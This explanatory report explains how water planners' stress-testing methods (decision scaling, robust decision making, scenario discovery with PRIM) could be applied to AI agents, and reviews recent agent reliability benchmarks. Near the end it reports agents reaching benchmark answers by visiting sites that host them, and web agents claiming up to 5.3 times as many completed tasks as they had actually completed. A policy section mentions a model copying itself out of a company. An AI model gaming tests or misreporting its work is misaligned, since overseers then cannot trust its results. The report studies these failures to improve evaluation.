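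California's tests cover a much larger system. The State Water Project and the federal Central Valley Project store water in the north of the state and pump it south from the Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta. In their 2018 report, Schwarz and colleagues tested the combined system under 54 climates, with warming of 0 to 4°C and rainfall changes from −20 to +30 percent. They applied each change to an 1,100-year climate record they had reconstructed using tree rings, so the test included droughts from long before modern measurements.

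The table gives three of their mid-century results. "Carryover storage" is the water left in the northern reservoirs at the end of September, which protects the state if the next winter is dry. The last two columns give the probability that performance will be worse than now, the first based on a large set of climate models and the second on the ten that California had recommended for its climate assessment.

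| Measure | Change with 2°C of warming and the same rainfall | Probability of decline, large set | Probability of decline, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern storage in April | −5% | 65% | 59% |
| Carryover storage | −20% | 95% | 95% |
| Water exported from the Delta | −15% | 93% | 89% |

The difference between April and September comes from snow. In a warmer climate, more of the winter's precipitation runs straight into the reservoirs, so they are still fairly full in spring, but less snow remains in the mountains to refill them over the summer. As the sea rises, operators also have to release more fresh water to keep salt out of the Delta.

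The probabilities hardly depend on which set of climate models is used, which makes the finding of a decline more credible. But the threshold was historical performance, so the 93 percent probability of decline includes very small declines and is not the probability of an unacceptable shortage. The estimated change in exports ranged from −50 to +10 percent, and a water agency would prepare very differently for a 2 percent loss than for a 50 percent loss.

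The test also relied on climate models more than the order of its steps might suggest. Schwarz and colleagues used the range of existing projections to decide which climates to include. If that range is only a lower bound on the uncertainty, as Brown and colleagues argue, a vulnerability could lie outside the grid. The system model could also represent a sea-level rise of only 0, 15 or 45 centimetres, so the test may have understated the damage in the warmest cases.

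Like the Boston example, the California study did not test an increase in year-to-year variability, which Schwarz and colleagues expected would make the vulnerabilities worse. The state has since added extreme rainfall to its tests as a third dimension alongside temperature and average rainfall, with increases of up to 35 percent (slides by Arnold, Singh and Shipman, 2025). This is encouraging because planners noticed what they had held fixed and began to vary it. But they knew from experience that intense storms mattered, and testers of a new kind of agent may have no comparable experience.

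### Matching the effort to the risk

A full stress test is expensive, and many projects do not need one. Ray and Brown estimate that decision scaling takes a couple of months and costs less than $100,000 if the models already exist. If analysts have to build the models, it can take one to two years and cost up to $200,000. Their guide for the World Bank therefore puts the stress test third in a four-phase decision tree, and a project reaches it only if simpler checks suggest that climate could matter.

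In the first phase, the project team asks whether the project is sensitive to climate at all. In the second, they use a simplified model to compare climate with other pressures, such as population growth. A project that raises no concern in either phase needs no further analysis. The rest go through a full stress test in the third phase. If a project does badly, the team tries to reduce the risk in a fourth phase, and if they change the design, they test it again.

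The second phase exists because climate is not always the biggest problem. Ray and Brown cite Ray, Kirshen and Watkins (2012), who found that population change would affect the water balance of Amman, Jordan, more than climate change would. But in a river basin in the southeastern United States, Lownsbery (2014) found that uncertainty about rainfall mattered more than urban or industrial growth. A general rule about which pressure to test would have been wrong in one of the two places.

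Ray and Brown's decision tree also changes when analysts write scenarios. They write them after the stress test, to describe the conditions that caused failure, whereas analysts usually write a few scenarios first and then test the system against them. If an assessor of the refund agent found that long lags and ambiguous messages cause trouble together, the assessor could describe a busy holiday weekend on which both occur, and ask the shop how likely that is. The story would also help staff understand the weakness.

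A company with hundreds of agents could also use the phases. An agent that only drafts replies for staff to approve might need just a short screening, while one that moves money would go through the full test. The risk is that the screening becomes a forecast, because a team that wrongly assumes an agent is insensitive to some condition won't run the test that would have revealed the mistake.

### Whether the results changed decisions

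Water agencies use the method. California published a further assessment, *Decision Scaling Evaluation of Climate Risks to the State Water Project* (Schwarz, Ray and Arnold, 2019), which updated the state's joint work with the University of Massachusetts. The California Department of Water Resources (2023) then developed new climate scenarios for the report it issues every two years on how much water the project can deliver. The scenarios draw on a stress test of the system and more than 100 climate projections, and do not depend on any single one (Schwarz, 2024). The stress tests have therefore changed what the state tells the agencies that buy its water.

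The department was still promoting the approach in May 2025. Maendly and Schwarz (2025), in *Why Decision Scaling*, told other water managers that the approach helps to "depoliticize future scenarios", since people can agree on what would break a system while disagreeing about the future climate. In their example, a levee built with three feet of spare height gives enough protection against a 200-year flood until 2050 but not in 2060. A manager can use that result to decide when to raise the levee, and can move the date if the climate changes faster or slower than expected.

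It is harder to show that a stress test has changed what anyone built or how they ran a system. The best candidate in California is the plan in Hoang (2025), *State Water Project Adaptation Strategy*. It responds to the weaknesses identified in the 2019 assessment, and the department says it will use the plan to guide future investments. The plan ranks a tunnel under the Delta as the most effective single measure, and finds that combining measures works better than any one alone.

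However, the department considered only measures it was already developing, and it left out their costs. It had published the final environmental report on the tunnel in December 2023, well before the plan. The analysis may have strengthened the case for the tunnel, but it did not produce the idea, and there is no sign that it led the department to drop a project it would otherwise have built. The plan's foreword also mentions a 2018 decision to keep an extra 300,000 acre-feet of water in Lake Oroville, but it gives rising drought risk as the reason and does not mention a stress test.

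In Colorado Springs, the analysis was part of the planning process, but the team did not use it to compare investments. Ray and Brown report that Great Lakes planners added contingencies for unlikely but catastrophic events to the rules for regulating Lake Superior. That is closer to a decision changed by the analysis, although other parts of the planning process could also have led to it.

The evidence that the method finds weaknesses is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it leads to better decisions. Part of the reason is that decision scaling has no procedure for managing the risks it reveals. Planners can revise a design and test it again, but the method offers no way to choose which changes to try or how to trade one objective against another. For projects with serious weaknesses and no simple remedy, Ray and Brown refer teams to other methods, including robust decision making.

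## The case for starting from a proposed plan

People who approve a deployment usually already have a plan and want to know whether to go ahead with it. Robust decision making (RDM), a method developed at the RAND Corporation in the United States, starts from a proposed plan. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes RDM as running the analysis backward. Analysts simulate the plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, look for what the failures have in common, and change the plan so that it fails in fewer of them.

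Predict-then-act analysis can stall when people disagree about the forecast. Lempert and colleagues add that agreement is also risky, because a plan built on a shared forecast may fail if the forecast is wrong.

### Models that explore assumptions

RDM grew out of an argument at RAND about computer simulations of war. In 1982, Argentina landed troops on the Falkland Islands, and Britain sent a task force on a two-month voyage to the South Atlantic. Everyone knew which forces each side had, so sceptics of combat simulations challenged colleagues who favoured them to predict how the war would go. The colleagues declined, saying that the simulations were meant to give insight. The sceptics wondered how a model could give insight if nobody trusted its predictions.

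In 1993, Steven Bankes distinguished consolidative models from exploratory ones. A consolidative model combines the known facts about a system. Once people have validated it, they can use it in place of the real system to make predictions. Each run of an exploratory model shows what would follow from one set of assumptions. Analysts look for patterns across thousands of runs, so nobody has to believe that any single run is accurate. If a plan fails in nearly every run where two particular assumptions hold, and rarely otherwise, that finding is useful even to people who disagree about whether the assumptions are true.

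*Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) illustrates RDM with a study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies. The model had 30 uncertain inputs, such as how fast new energy technologies become cheaper and how quickly buyers learn about them from each other. The researchers assembled 1,611 combinations of inputs that all reproduced the history of 1950 to 2000. Across these combinations, the model's projections of emissions in the middle of this century differed by as much as a factor of ten, so the researchers could not choose one for prediction based on how well it fit the historical record.

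They could still compare policies. A carbon tax alone did best where new technologies would spread easily and climate damage was low, and a tax combined with subsidies did best elsewhere. This finding rested on only six of the 30 inputs, so the researchers ran a search algorithm over the others to look for futures that would contradict it, and found none. The search is a good check on the choice of inputs, but it cannot correct the model itself, because any mechanism missing from all 1,611 versions will also be missing from the patterns analysts find in them.

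### What a plan takes for granted

RDM also draws on assumption-based planning, which RAND developed to help the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War. Planners identify the load-bearing assumptions in an organisation's written plan, meaning those that would make the plan fail if they were wrong. They then ask which of these could prove wrong while the plan is in force.

Suppose the online shop proposes to let its agent pay refunds of up to $50 without approval. The plan assumes that the order records are fairly up to date and that few customers lie about small orders. For an assumption that could fail, the shop can take a shaping action to make failure less likely, such as buying a faster database, and a hedging action to prepare for failure, such as training extra staff to take over refunds. It can also set up a signpost, a measurement that planners choose in advance along with the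 value at which they will change the plan. For example, the shop might monitor the age of its records and send every refund to staff once the records are more than six hours old.

Planners who only read the plan will find the assumptions they recognise as such. They may miss two mild problems that are harmless alone but would together make the plan fail. RDM adds simulation to look for such combinations. Analysts and stakeholders first set out the problem under four headings, known as XLRM.

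| Heading | What it covers | For the refund plan |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainties (X) | Conditions the planners do not control | Database lag, ambiguous messages, attempted fraud |
| Levers (L) | Actions the planners can take | Payment limit, staff approval, a rule for stopping payments |
| Relationships (R) | How outcomes follow from conditions and actions | A simulated shop with the agent working in it |
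| Measures (M) | What counts as doing well or badly | Correct payments per 1,000, altered records, time to refund |

Each future is one combination of values for the uncertainties. The analysts run the plan in every future, identify the conditions that distinguish the futures in which it fails, and suggest changes to the levers. They then test the revised plan in the same way and show the decision makers its benefits and drawbacks. People often think of new options or worries at this point, so the analysts may repeat the process several times.

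The relationships are the hardest part of the table to fill in for an agent. Water planners can check their models of rivers and reservoirs against decades of records. The shop can run the real agent instead of modeling it, but it still has to simulate the customers, and a simulated fraudster may be much less inventive than a real one.

### How scenario discovery finds the failures

Scenario discovery is a statistical search for simple conditions that distinguish the futures in which a plan fails. Until someone can identify what those futures have in common, a thousand simulations are of little use to a manager. Analysts draw a random value for each uncertainty, simulate the plan, and label each future 1 if the plan fails and 0 if it doesn't. Under deep uncertainty, they usually give every value in a range the same chance of being drawn because nobody can agree on better odds.

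They then usually apply the patient rule induction method (PRIM), which searches for a box, meaning a range of values for one or more uncertainties, in which failures are concentrated. *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov and Böhm, 2019) sets out the method's steps in detail. Suppose the shop simulates its $50 plan in 100 futures, varying the database lag and the share of ambiguous messages, and the plan fails in 20 of them.

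PRIM starts with a box that contains all 100 futures and considers trimming a small share, say a tenth, from each side. It could remove the ten futures with the shortest lag, the ten with the longest, the ten with the fewest ambiguous messages or the ten with the most. If the ten shortest lags include no failures, removing them leaves 20 failures in 90 futures, or 22 percent. If the ten longest lags include five failures, removing those leaves 15 in 90, or 17 percent. PRIM makes whichever cut leaves the highest proportion of failures, then repeats the process on the smaller box until few futures remain. Keeping the cuts small limits the harm from one bad choice. Afterwards, PRIM can expand a box as long as the proportion of failures inside does not fall.

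The result is a series of boxes, each inside the one before, and the analyst has to choose among them. Two measures help:

Coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

Density = failures inside the box ÷ all futures inside the box

The table gives four boxes that PRIM might produce for the refund plan.

| Box | Futures inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 100 | 20 | 20/20 = 100% | 20/100 = 20% |
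| Lag over 6 hours | 50 | 19 | 19/20 = 95% | 19/50 = 38% |
| Lag over 6 hours and over 10% of messages ambiguous | 20 | 16 | 16/20 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Lag over 12 hours and over 15% of messages ambiguous | 10 | 10 | 10/20 = 50% | 10/10 = 100% |

As the box shrinks, density rises and coverage falls. The plan fails in every future in the smallest box, but the shop would miss half the failures if it prepared only for those futures. The box with 80 percent on both measures is probably the most useful, because it accounts for most of the failures and gives the shop a reason to adopt the six-hour signpost. The four failures it leaves out may have a different cause, such as organised fraud, so the analyst can run PRIM again on the remaining futures to look for a second box.

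A density of 80 percent means that the plan failed in 80 percent of the simulated futures that met those conditions. The shop chose which futures to simulate, so the plan's chance of failing under those conditions in real life may be different. The overall failure rate of 20 percent also depends on that choice. If the shop had simulated lags of up to 48 hours instead of 24, it would probably have counted more failures with the same agent.

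Real results are often less tidy. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for software used in RDM, applies PRIM to 882 simulated cases, 89 of them of interest. The first run ends with a box of 45 cases, all of interest, so the density is 100 percent. But the coverage is only 51 percent, and the box restricts six uncertainties. Few managers could keep six conditions in mind, so an analyst might well return to an earlier box with fewer conditions and accept some false alarms.

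Arzamasov and Böhm also show that PRIM is unreliable when there are few simulations. PRIM chooses each cut by estimating the proportion of failures in the strip it would remove. If the true proportion is μ and the strip contains n futures, the variance of the estimate is μ(1 − μ)/n. If μ is 20 percent and the strip contains ten futures, the standard error is about 13 percentage points. Once the box contains only 20 futures, a strip with a tenth of them has two, and the standard error rises to 28 points. The box's edges then depend largely on chance, and a second set of simulations could give a noticeably different box.

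Their remedy is to train a statistical model on the simulations, use it to label many new futures, and run PRIM on those. In their experiments, this reduced the number of simulations needed by 75 percent on average. The reduction depends on the statistical model being accurate. If the original simulations missed a small pocket of failures, the model cannot recover them.

Analysts sometimes use decision trees instead of PRIM, applying a series of yes-or-no conditions to divide all the futures into regions. According to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), trees often do better than PRIM on coverage and density, but studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy analysis. With PRIM, an analyst can work with decision makers to trade some accuracy for a box they understand.

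### A water plan that failed in 120 futures

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in Southern California, adopted a long-range plan in 2005 to increase groundwater use by 75 percent and recycled water use by 600 percent. The agency had not considered climate change. Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures. The plan failed in about 120 of them, with the agency defining failure as a total cost, including the cost of shortages, at least 20 percent above the original best estimate.

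RAND varied six uncertainties, and scenario discovery linked three of them to the plan's failures. The plan did poorly when rainfall fell by at least 10 percent, the share of rain reaching the aquifers fell by at least 3 percent, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. Lempert and colleagues say the plan should do reasonably well unless all three happen together. But the plan failed in 60 percent of the futures tested, so if it failed only when all three conditions held, they must have held together in at least 60 percent of those futures. Lempert and colleagues do not give the coverage or density of this set of conditions, so it is hard to tell how many failures had some other cause.

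RAND then compared fixed plans with adaptive ones. In the adaptive plans, the agency would check the gap between projected supply and demand every five years and take corrective action if the gap exceeded a set value. When RAND kept the 2005 plan's early investments and added only this rule, the number of failures dropped from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan that also expanded recycling and stored more water in wet years. That plan had 25 failures.

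The signpost thus accounted for nearly all of the improvement. It worked because water shortages develop slowly enough for a check every five years to catch them. The shop could also use a signpost for database lag, which it can measure every minute, but a signpost would help much less with a large fraudulent payment that the agent makes in seconds.

Lempert and colleagues report that the agency won support for the plan even from constituents who doubted climate change. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) claims more broadly that such methods can repair conversations among experts, decision makers and the public. The Inland Empire case fits that claim, though the evidence comes from the people who developed the method. Researchers have evaluated RDM in some laboratory and field studies, but too few to say how often it leads to better decisions.

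### The Colorado River

The largest application of RDM to water is probably the study of the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people in seven US states and flows to Mexico. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages the river's big dams with the states, had RAND try the method in a pilot and then used it for the main study. The results are in the Bureau's *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study* (2012).

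The team tested a plan to carry on with no new measures. They combined many possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of rules for running the reservoirs after 2026. This produced 23,508 futures, which they simulated month by month from 2012 to 2060. Some of the flow sequences came from measurements, some from tree rings and similar records of the distant past, and some from climate models.

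For the upper basin, the plan failed if too little water passed Lee Ferry, the point where the upper states hand the river over to the lower ones. This happened in 19 percent of the futures. The team tried many descriptions of the flow, such as its trend, its variance and the driest period of five, eight or ten years, and found that two conditions were enough:

- the average natural flow over the whole period was below 13.8 million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot covers an acre of land to a depth of one foot);
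- the driest eight years averaged below 11.2 million acre-feet a year.

The box had a coverage of 85 percent and a density of 87 percent, so it contained about 19 percent of all futures, and the plan failed in only about 3.5 percent of the futures outside it. Both conditions were necessary, because many futures had a severe eight-year drought but a higher long-term average, and the plan did not fail in most of those. The choice of demand projection and reservoir rules made little difference to this result.

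For the lower basin, the plan failed if Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, fell below an elevation of 1,000 feet in any month. This happened in 47 percent of the futures. The main conditions for failure were milder, with a long-term average flow below 15 million acre-feet and an eight-year drought averaging below 13 million. The river had been through such conditions before, so the lower basin was vulnerable even without climate change.

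As with the refund plan, these percentages are not probabilities. The sources of flow data provided different numbers of sequences, so the team repeated some at random to give every source equal weight. The Bureau of Reclamation tried other weightings and found only modest differences in the conditions that marked failure. That result matters more to planners than the percentages.

The team then tested four portfolios of new measures, including desalination, water reuse and conservation in cities and on farms. In each simulated year, the model checked the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell and the river's flow over the previous five years. If these fell below set values, it added the next measure on a list ranked by cost-effectiveness.

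In futures with declining supply, the most comprehensive portfolio and one that focused on reliability did best at protecting Lake Mead, at a cost of $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A portfolio that favoured the environment gave less protection and cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion. Some of the adaptive strategies still led to too little spending in the driest futures and too much in the wettest, partly because their triggers were simple and partly because no one can tell from a few dry years whether the next decade will be dry. The basin states went on to develop the measures with the least regret, those that would look least mistaken in hindsight.

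In a 2015 follow-up study, Bloom worked out when planners should move from one level of investment to another. On one path, the basin would add 2.1 million acre-feet a year of new supply or savings by 2030. If river flows and the planners' updated beliefs by then pointed to a severe decline, the basin would raise that to more than 3.6 million in the following decade. Bloom also found that if a severe decline was about 30 percent likely, none of the measures in the original study would be enough, and the basin would need bigger changes, such as new ways of pricing and trading water. Bloom therefore brought probabilities back into the analysis, but only to answer a question that the simulations had already made specific.

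### How RDM differs from decision scaling

Decision scaling and RDM both involve running a model many times before settling on a forecast. The main difference is that decision scaling measures how a system responds to stress and maps the result, while RDM tests a particular plan. Conditions that make one plan fail may be harmless to another, so if the shop changes its limit from $50 to $20, an RDM analyst has to run the futures again and may find a different box.

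They also find the failing conditions differently. The California planners chose two climate variables and worked through a grid of 54 combinations. This gave them a complete map of those two variables, but the number of runs in a grid grows quickly as variables are added. With ten levels for each variable, two variables need 100 runs and six need a million. An RDM analyst samples combinations at random and uses PRIM to identify which variables matter. The analyst can then include many more uncertainties, but gets a rougher picture of each one.

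Because of this, RDM is better suited to uncertainties about human behaviour, for which nobody has good data. Lempert and colleagues give the example of a US programme that promised to cover insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. In 2007, Congress was debating whether to renew the programme and wanted to know whether it would save taxpayers money. The answer depended heavily on how generously a future Congress would compensate uninsured owners. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay them nothing, and concluded that the programme would cost money.

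RAND varied the compensation from 0 to 100 percent of losses, along with 16 other factors. The amount of compensation and the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses mattered most. The programme saved money across most of the range, and assuming almost any compensation above zero would have reversed the official conclusion. Congress renewed the programme, though not necessarily because of the analysis. The example is a good argument for varying an assumption that nobody can forecast, since the two agencies had in effect made a forecast by setting compensation to zero.

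The methods overlap. The reservoir tests in Colorado Springs and California also assumed particular operating rules, which amount to a plan, and Brown and colleagues used random weather rather than a grid for Boston. RAND lists decision scaling as a separate method but describes RDM as a general framework that can include parts of other methods. An analyst could first map a system's sensitivity to learn which conditions matter, then use RDM to improve a plan.

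Both methods still require people to choose which uncertainties to include. PRIM can show that 15 of 17 factors hardly matter, but it cannot find a factor that was left out of the model. When no suitable model exists, RDM also requires building one, which many organisations cannot afford.

### Proposals to use RDM for AI

Proposals to apply RDM to AI have so far focused mostly on government and company policy. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) examines the documents in which AI developers state which capabilities would make them add safeguards or hold back a model. These documents already contain something like signposts, since a test result can trigger stricter rules. Mengesha argues that they concentrate on preventing harm and include too little on how organisations would work together if prevention failed. For example, they have no clear response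 to a model that copies itself out of a company but then fails to improve itself, or to a cyberattack that disrupts safety procedures in biology laboratories.

Mengesha's solution is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans for responding to them. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do, and what resources it had set aside. The authority could then look for gaps and conflicts, such as two organisations each waiting for the other to act. To discourage empty promises, organisations might post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when their triggers were met.

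Mengesha also explains that companies may resist because they would bear the cost of preparing while everyone shared the benefit, and because a published trigger would limit their freedom to decide later. Triggers are also hard to set. If they go off too easily, people stop believing them, and if they are too hard to set off, harm builds up unnoticed.

The registry would be useful for coordination, but it uses only part of RDM. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, whereas RDM analysts find them by simulating a plan and seeing where it fails. An organisation would have no plan for an event the panel had not thought of, and a list of named failures has the same weakness. Mengesha has not simulated how the registry or any company's policy would perform.

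*Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, stays closer to the original method. *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty* introduces the techniques to policy researchers, and *Rebooting AI Governance* applies the XLRM headings to AI. It suggests a simulation in which developers, regulators and users each follow their own rules and react to one another. Analysts would find the futures in which a policy does badly, use an optimisation algorithm to design better policies for those futures, and test the new policies in tens of thousands of others. The article calls its two examples, on fairness and existential risk, "very rough and preliminary", and neither has results.

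Another proposal from 2026 is for an open-source model that AI policy groups could adapt to test their own strategies. The model might simulate a blockade of Taiwan with different outcomes for its chip factories and different reactions from other governments. One risk is that groups using the same model would overlook the same things, whereas groups that plan separately are more likely to make different mistakes.

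A simulation of AI policy would need rules for how a company responds to a new regulation, or how a government behaves in a crisis, and there are few records to check them against. The carbon study had a similar problem, but it could at least discard versions of its model that failed to reproduce 50 years of history. The record for AI policy is so short that almost any set of rules would fit it.

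Testing an agent is easier in this respect, because testers can observe the agent directly. Even so, as of early December 2026, no published evaluation of an AI agent appears to use RDM or decision scaling by name. Evaluators may be doing something similar under another name, but nobody seems to have taken a proposed deployment through the whole loop of simulation, scenario discovery and revision.

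The shop need not run a long test in every future. To be 95 percent confident that the refund agent makes at least 999 correct payments in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 simulated refunds without an error. Across 100 futures, that would take 300,000 refunds. But an agent that gets only 970 in 1,000 right will make at least one mistake in 100 refunds about 95 percent of the time. The shop could therefore screen all 100 futures with 10,000 refunds, run PRIM on the results, and save the longer tests for futures near the edges of the box, where the shop is least sure whether the plan passes.

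## Measuring how an AI agent responds to stress

A response surface for an AI agent would give its performance at each combination of stressor levels, as the function g did for Boston's reservoirs. Since early 2026, several research groups have measured parts of such a surface. They usually break an agent's tools or reword its instructions and count how often it still finishes the task.

### From a reservoir to an agent

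Most parts of a reservoir study have a counterpart in an agent study.

| Part of the study | Boston reservoirs | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | A computer model of two reservoirs | The real agent, working in a copy of the shop |
| Stressors | Temperature and rainfall | Classes such as tool faults, database lag and ambiguous messages |
| Performance | How often customers got all the water they wanted | Correct payments, or broken rules, per 1,000 refunds |
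| Threshold | 95 percent | 999 correct payments and no altered records |
| One trial | 50 years of simulated weather | One refund |

Unlike a reservoir model, which produces the same output from the same weather data, an agent may handle the same refund correctly one time and wrongly the next. A tester therefore has to repeat each condition many times and estimate how often the agent fails.

Unlike a reservoir, which has no influence on the weather, an agent also partly decides which stress it meets. Testers usually create tool problems by fault injection, in which software placed between the agent and a tool makes some calls fail or return wrong data. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) made a simulated airline's booking tool report that it had changed a reservation when it had not. An agent could discover this by rereading the reservation. In all 29 of its runs, GPT-5.6 Luna did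 so before its first message or action that depended on whether the change had gone through, and it treated the false report as true in only one run. GPT-5.6 Terra usually reread the reservation only after such a message or action, and DeepSeek V4 Pro never reread it in 30 runs.

The testers injected the same kind of fault each time, but the agents had seen different evidence by the time their actions first depended on the outcome of the change. In 11 of 89 groups of repeated runs, the timing varied even though the same agent was repeating the same case. Controlling the fault therefore doesn't fully control the test condition, so testers should also record what the agent had seen by the time it went wrong.

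### ReliabilityBench

Aayush Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, comes closest to a response surface for agents. (The paper carries the date January 2025 but came out in January 2026.) Gupta describes an agent's reliability with a function of three variables:

R(k, ε, λ)

Here k is the number of times the agent attempts the same task, ε is how much the tester altered the instructions, and λ is how often tools fail. R is the probability, averaged over tasks, that all k attempts succeed. If attempts are independent and each has a 90 percent chance of success, R is 81 percent for two attempts and 35 percent for ten.

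To raise ε, the tester rewords a request without changing its goal, for example by swapping in synonyms, adding irrelevant details or inserting a correction halfway through. The tester can then judge every version by the same final result. For example, if the task is to book Bob the cheapest flight from London to Paris, the agent succeeds when he has a confirmed seat on the $300 flight rather than the $500 one. To raise λ, the tester injects more faults. At λ = 0.2, 15 to 20 percent of tool calls go wrong, through timeouts, refusals for exceeding a rate limit, incomplete answers, changed data formats or stale data.

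Gupta defines a critical threshold as the point (k\*, ε\*, λ\*) at which R drops below an acceptable level θ. With three variables, there will usually be many such points. R might fall below θ when instructions are heavily altered and a few faults occur, or when instructions are lightly altered and many faults occur. The threshold is therefore a boundary through the grid, like the one between passing and failing climates in Boston, and a tester needs to test enough points to trace it.

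The experiment used 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta tested two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each with two kinds of agent software: ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting, and Reflexion, which adds a step in which the model reviews its failures. Each agent attempted every task twice at each combination of ε (0, 0.1 or 0.2) and λ (0 or 0.2), for 480 runs per model. Another 320 runs tested separate types of fault, bringing the total to 1,280.

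The measured surface for each agent has six points, all with k = 2. These are enough to show whether performance falls, but not to locate a boundary. Gupta neither chooses a θ nor reports a critical threshold. Newer models have long since replaced both of those tested. The experiment cost about $10, so repeating it on a larger grid would be easy.

The results support some of the main claims much better than others. The run counts below follow from the reported percentages and the design.

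| Claim | Result for Gemini 2.0 Flash or in the fault tests |
|---|---|
| Altered instructions cut success from 96.9 to 88.1 percent | 155 successes in 160 runs, against 141 in 160 |
| The simpler agent, ReAct, holds up better than Reflexion | 72 successes in 80 runs at ε = 0.2, against 69 in 80 |
| Rate limits do more damage than other faults | 75 successes in 80 runs, against 77 in 80 with mixed faults |
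| Single-run scores overestimate reliability by 20 to 40 percent | No loss this large; the biggest is about 13 points |

The first result is unlikely to be due to chance, although all 160 runs at each level share the same 20 tasks. The evidence for a difference between ReAct and Reflexion is much weaker. At ε = 0.2, ReAct failed six more runs than with the original instructions and Reflexion failed eight more, so the claim that the simpler agent degrades less depends on a difference of two runs. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that reflection alone does not make an agent's recovery reliable, which is consistent with Gupta's result but does not show that the simpler design is better.

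The effect of faults is also unclear. Gupta reports that they lowered ReAct's success rate by 7.5 percentage points and Reflexion's by 10, which are exactly the losses that another table gives for altered instructions. In the separate fault tests, agents facing a mix of faults at the same λ still succeeded 96.25 percent of the time, so the loss there was at most 3.75 points. The plotted surface starts at 96.88 percent with no faults and no alterations, but no whole number of successes in that point's 80 runs gives this figure, which instead matches the average over both fault levels. Gupta's surface is therefore more useful as a design than as a set of measurements.

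### Robustness as a ratio

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, compare an agent's accuracy under stress with its ordinary accuracy:

robustness = min(accuracy under stress ÷ ordinary accuracy, 1)

If the refund agent handles 80 percent of test cases correctly in normal conditions and 72 percent with tool faults, its fault robustness is 0.9. The score is capped at 1, so an agent that does better under stress still scores 1.

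The researchers calculated three such ratios. For fault robustness, they injected tool faults with a probability of 0.2. For environment robustness, they changed names and data formats, such as the date format in a database. For prompt robustness, they gave the agent five paraphrases of each instruction. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. From τ-bench, they used the 26 of 50 airline customer service tasks that had no known errors.

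On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, fault robustness ranged from 0.81 to 1.00, and 12 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95. Environment robustness was similar, from 0.82 to 1.00. Prompt robustness was lower, from 0.76 to 0.96, and only two agents scored at least 0.95. Rabanser and colleagues found it counterintuitive that agents handled technical failures better than changes in wording.

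Whether an agent gets a high fault score depends on which faults the tester chose. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo and Owotogbe, 2026), many of the faults were permanent. The agents' average score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, a ratio of 0.40, and the larger of the two models retained no more of its score than the smaller. The paper tested different models from the Princeton study, so the permanence of the faults may not explain the whole gap between their results. But an agent can get past a brief timeout by retrying, which won't work if the tool has stopped working for good, so a fault rate means little unless the tester also reports how long the faults last.

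The ratio is meant to separate robustness from ability, which helps when comparing models but can mislead a shop. One agent on the tracker has an accuracy of 50 percent and a prompt robustness of 0.96, so it would get about 48 percent of tasks right with reworded instructions. Another has an accuracy of 80 percent and a prompt robustness of 0.90, so it would get about 72 percent right. The shop's threshold applies to accuracy with reworded instructions, and the second agent is much closer to meeting it despite its lower ratio. The test also used only one level of each stressor, so it measured how far performance fell at that level but not the level at which it started to fall.

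An agent can also get a high ratio by cheating, because rewording a question makes little difference if the agent looks up the answer. When Rabanser and colleagues audited their GAIA set-up, they found many cases in which the agent went straight to a website that hosted the answers. They blocked the common sources and closed two other leaks before publishing the final results.

They also keep rule violations out of their overall reliability score. These include charging the wrong amount or failing to check a customer's identity. They calculate a separate safety score:

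safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The researchers leave this score out of the average because the worst violations are rare, so an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 percent would still have an excellent average. Instead, they treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint.

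Even the separate score can be high when the violations are worrying. One agent on the tracker broke a rule in about 6 percent of tasks, with an average severity of 0.53, and still scored 0.97. Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, but the most common violation across all models was an incorrect charge or refund. A shop should therefore count each serious kind of violation directly and set a limit for it.

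Rabanser and colleagues exclude adversarial attacks and value alignment from their study, so a good score is not evidence that an agent would resist a fraudster's hidden instructions. They also note that an agent can be consistent and robust while pursuing goals its users did not intend.

### Tests of newer agents

Agents that use websites face a wider range of problems. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) built ten websites and gave eight models 149 tasks, first in normal conditions and then under six kinds of stress. It measured how many checkpoints (required steps and results) an agent reached.

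| Condition | Average share of checkpoints reached |
|---|---|
| Normal | About 54% |
| Cluttered or misleading page code | 49.8% |
| Actions that sometimes fail | 46.1% |
| Distorted page layout | 45.8% |
| Pop-up windows | 43.0% |
| Double-click needed, with a notice | 31.3% |
| Double-click needed, without a notice | 26.2% |

Human testers reached every checkpoint in all seven conditions, and the unannounced double-click requirement added less than one step on average. The agents' performance fell by about half. They could see that a single click had only selected an item, but they often kept clicking or gave up. Under stress, they also claimed to have completed up to 5.3 times as many tasks as they had. Anyone relying on the agents' own reports would have missed most of these failures.

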